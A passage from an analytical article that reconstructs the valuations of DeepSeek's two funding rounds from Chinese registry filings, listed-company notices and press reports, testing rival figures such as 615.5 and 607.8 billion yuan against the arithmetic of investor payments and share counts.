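| Venture capital | 9.00 | 32.47 | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| State investors | 0.98 | 28.48 | 18.8% | about 19% |
| Liang Wenfeng | 20.00 | 0 | 12.8% | – |
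| Total | 50.98 | 105.52 | 100% | |

This classification needs only a few judgement calls and matches two figures to the first decimal place, although anyone who tries enough ways of sorting 31 partners will find one that fits. It would also fit the October list of investors if The Information's source listed Shixi's fund under CXMT and China Fortune-Tech's under SMIC, counting both funds as technology companies. It is unknown which of the two 1.5-billion-yuan firms counted as a state investor.

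### How independent the checks are

Most of these checks compare one part of The Information's article with another. The payments by Tencent, Monolith and Boyu, the two ranges and the percentages probably all came from one list of investors and amounts. The registry confirms the proportions on that list, which somebody inventing the amounts could not have guessed. But if the list had overstated every payment by the same factor, the proportions would still match the registry.

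Evidence on the scale has to come from other sources, the best of which are notices by listed companies. Perfect World announced the size of Shixiang's fund, 3.65 billion yuan, as well as the size of Monolith's, according to 动察Beating. The sizes of two CATL-linked funds can be calculated from the commitments and percentages in CATL's September notices.

| Fund | Size of the fund (billion yuan) | Calculated payment for its DeepSeek stake (billion yuan) | Portion of the fund used |
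| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monolith (Tianjin Lisi Xingshen) | 7.52 | 7.50 | 99.7% |
| Shixiang (Shixiang Shangshi) | 3.65 | 3.50 | 96% |
| CATL-linked (Xiamen Shidai Shenyuan) | 4.90 | 4.64 | 95% |
| CATL-linked (Xiamen Shidai Yiyuan) | 5.77 | 5.14 | 89% |

All four funds had raised enough for the calculated payment, with a little left over for fees and other costs. Monolith's fund had the smallest margin, and at a price 0.3% higher its stake would have cost more than the fund had raised. The notices are weaker evidence against a lower price, because a fund can hold money back or spend it on something else. But at half the price, all four would have raised about twice what they needed, and Monolith's fund for the first round spent all its money on DeepSeek.

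Caijing's August report of a 5-billion-yuan investment by Shixi Capital, including 1.5 billion from GigaDevice, also supports this calculation, since the two partners' shares convert to 3.5 billion and 1.5 billion yuan. Caijing's figures came from investors close to Shixi and appeared almost three months before The Information's list, so the two reports are unlikely to share a source.

### Testing the rival valuations

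#### 615.5 billion yuan

The most widely repeated valuation of DeepSeek, 615.5 billion yuan, does not fit the filings. The new shares make up 17.427% of the enlarged capital (3,471,211 / 19,918,707), so at that valuation they would be worth 107.3 billion yuan. That is 1.8 billion more than the reported round of 105.5 billion, so articles that give both figures contradict the registry.

If the valuation is correct and the round was larger than reported, Monolith would have paid 7.62 billion yuan for its stake, about 100 million more than its fund had raised. Tencent would have paid 10.17 billion and Midea 3.05 billion.

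Registered capital excludes employee options, so they could in principle explain a higher figure. But the pool that 动察Beating describes from the first round would be worth about 25 billion yuan at the second-round price, bringing the total to roughly 630 billion. A pool worth 10 billion would bring the total to 615.5 billion, but nobody has reported one.

#### 611 billion yuan

Dividing the platform's money by its share (104.5 billion yuan / 0.17265) gives a valuation of about 605.5 billion yuan, as does dividing all the new money by all the new shares (105.5 billion / 0.17427). Dividing the round's full 105.5 billion by the platform's 17.265% gives 611 billion, which is too high because the 105.5 billion includes the state fund's payment while the 17.265% leaves out the fund's shares.

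This error gives 611 billion, which lies between the correct result and 615.5 billion, so a journalist who made it could reasonably conclude that the published valuation was about right and that the difference was due to rounding.

#### 607.8 billion yuan

If Monolith's fund had spent its entire 7.52 billion yuan on its 1.24% of DeepSeek, the post-money valuation would be 607.1 billion yuan. That is close to the figure now財經 carried, but it is still 0.7 billion short and assumes the fund kept no money for costs.

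Rounding the capital increase gets closer to 607.8 billion. The November reports gave the increase as about 21.1%. Dividing 105.5 billion by a rounded 21% would give a pre-money valuation of 502.38 billion. Adding the new money gives 607.88 billion, or 607.8 billion if the last digit is cut off instead of rounded up. With 21.1%, the same method gives 500.0 billion before the new money and 605.5 billion after it.

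This explanation is simpler than a conversion into dollars and back, but both are guesses. In either case, 607.8 billion would be a distorted version of 605.5 billion, not a separate estimate.

### Applying the method to the first round

The method's result for the first round can be checked against the valuation of about 350.9 billion yuan in Anhui Korrun's notice. The result depends heavily on which money and which shares are counted.

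| Money counted | Amount (billion yuan) | Shares counted | Their part of the total | Implied post-money valuation (billion yuan) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside investors | 30.98 | July increase | 8.80% | 352 |
| Outside investors and Liang | 50.98 | July increase | 8.80% | 579 |
| Outside investors and Liang | 50.98 | April and July increases | 39.20% | 130 |

The valuation calculated from the outside investors' payments is within about 1 billion yuan of the known figure. The difference comes from a rounded payment: 投中网 reported that Monolith paid 3 billion yuan, but the fund paid 2.9 billion according to Korrun's notice. With that correction, outside investors paid 30.88 billion, which gives a post-money valuation of 350.9 billion, the same as in the notice. The pre-money valuation was then 320 billion, or 21,333 yuan for each yuan of registered capital.

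Adding Liang's reported 20 billion yuan gives 579 billion. This cannot be right, because it is far above every valuation reported at the time and would mean DeepSeek's value had fallen by the second round, when the pre-money valuation was 500 billion. The method assumes all the money bought the new shares at one price, but Liang took none of the shares issued in July.

If his money instead paid for the 5 million yuan of capital he subscribed in April, he paid 4,000 yuan for each yuan of registered capital, less than a fifth of what outsiders paid soon afterwards. Including those shares averages two very different prices and produces the equally implausible 130 billion in the last row.

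The price a founder pays for new shares is weak evidence of a company's value. In April, Liang and Ningbo Cheng'en were the only shareholders. Issuing new shares to Liang changed how the company was divided between him and his colleagues in that partnership, and the two sides could agree on any price. Outside investors have no such reason to accept an arbitrary price, so the calculation should use only the money they invested and the shares they received.

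The second round is easier to calculate because Liang subscribed none of the new capital, and no report says he contributed money. The outside investors paid the full 105.5 billion yuan. If Liang had contributed part of that total without receiving new shares, the investors' payments would have been too small for the shares they received at a pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan.

The price of each yuan of registered capital rose 42.5%, from 21,333 yuan at the June closing to about 30,400 yuan in the second round, which was reported complete in October. Tencent's first 10 billion yuan bought about 468,750 yuan of capital, or roughly a third of Hangzhou Chengli, which is consistent with 动察Beating's report that it held more than 30%. Including its second purchase, Tencent holds about 4% of DeepSeek. It paid 20 billion yuan for shares worth about 24.2 billion at the second-round price, although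 it cannot yet sell them.
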